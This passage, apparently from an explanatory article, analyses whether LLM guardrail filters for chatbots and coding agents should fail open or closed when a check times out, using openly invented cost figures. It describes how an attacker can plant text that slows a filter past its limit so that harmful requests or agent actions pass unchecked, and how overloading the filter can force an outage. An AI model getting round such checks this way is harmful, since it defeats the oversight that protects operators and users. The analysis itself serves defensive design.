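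LiteLLM's documentation recommends the same Cygnal configuration, which fails open, for the coding agent Claude Code. Failing open is harder to justify for a coding agent than for a chatbot, because a coding agent can delete files and run commands. In one of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, planted text lengthened the average check to more than 35 seconds. They didn't test Cygnal, but a guard that slow would exceed LiteLLM's time limit, and the agent's action would go ahead unchecked.

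### A comparison with invented figures

An example with invented figures shows when each choice is cheaper. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, 1% of them harmful, and the filter fails on one check in a thousand. If failures are random, about 10 of the 1,000 failed checks each day involve harmful requests and 990 involve harmless ones. Suppose also that stopping a harmless request costs $1 in lost business.

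| Damage from one harmful request | Daily cost of failing open | Daily cost of failing closed |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $500 | $990 |
| $99 | $990 | $990 |
| $5,000 | $50,000 | $990 |

At $50, which might fit a comment form, failing open is cheaper. At $5,000, which might fit an agent that can delete a company's files, failing closed costs about one-fiftieth as much as failing open. The cheaper option changes at $99.

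In general, let *h* be the share of harmful requests, *D* the damage from letting one through and *B* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Failing open is cheaper when

*h* × *D* < (1 − *h*) × *B*.

The choice therefore also depends on how common harmful requests are. If each one causes $50 of damage, failing closed becomes cheaper once they exceed about 2% of all requests. A more reliable filter reduces the expected cost of both choices by the same proportion, so it doesn't change which one is cheaper.

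### When the attacker causes the failure

The calculation assumes that a harmful request is no more likely than a harmless one to make the filter fail. That assumption is reasonable for a power cut or a bad update, but an attacker who knows what text slows the filter can include it in the harmful request.

Suppose attackers do this with 1,000 of the service's 10,000 harmful requests a day, while accidental failures continue at the same rate among the rest. The filter now fails on 1,009 harmful requests and 990 harmless ones. At $50 of damage per harmful request, failing open now costs $50,450 a day instead of $500, while failing closed still costs $990. Failing open would now be cheaper only if a harmful request did less than 98 cents of damage.

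In the formula, *h* should therefore be the share of harmful requests among failed checks. That share has risen from 1% to just over 50%, although the share among all requests is still 1%. Past records are a poor guide to the share among failed checks, because attackers have little reason to cause failures until they discover that a failure lets their requests through.

Failing closed has the opposite weakness, because an attacker who overloads the filter can block legitimate requests. Suppose an attacker keeps the filter busy until 100,000 checks have failed, of which the usual 1% involve harmful requests. Failing closed blocks the 99,000 harmless requests, which costs $99,000, while failing open lets through the 1,000 harmful ones, which costs $50,000. But the attacker can also send harmful requests of their own while the filter is open, and 980 of them would make the two costs equal.

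The choice depends partly on whether a single check or the whole filter has failed. If one check reaches its limit while the others finish, the text being checked is probably the cause. Refusing that request does little harm, and an attacker who sent it has blocked only themselves. If an agent read the text from a web page, the refusal may interrupt an innocent user's task, but other users can carry on. If the whole filter is down, refusing everything gives the attacker a complete outage, so the operator has to weigh the harm of stopping traffic against the harm of passing it unchecked, as above. Per-sender limits and separate worker processes make it less likely that one slow text will bring down the whole filter.

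By this reasoning, Fiddler's default of letting a request through when a check times out is the riskier of its two settings, because the text being checked may have caused the delay. Fiddler's sample configuration for LiteLLM overrides that default and blocks the request, so operators who copy the sample are better protected than those who leave the setting out.
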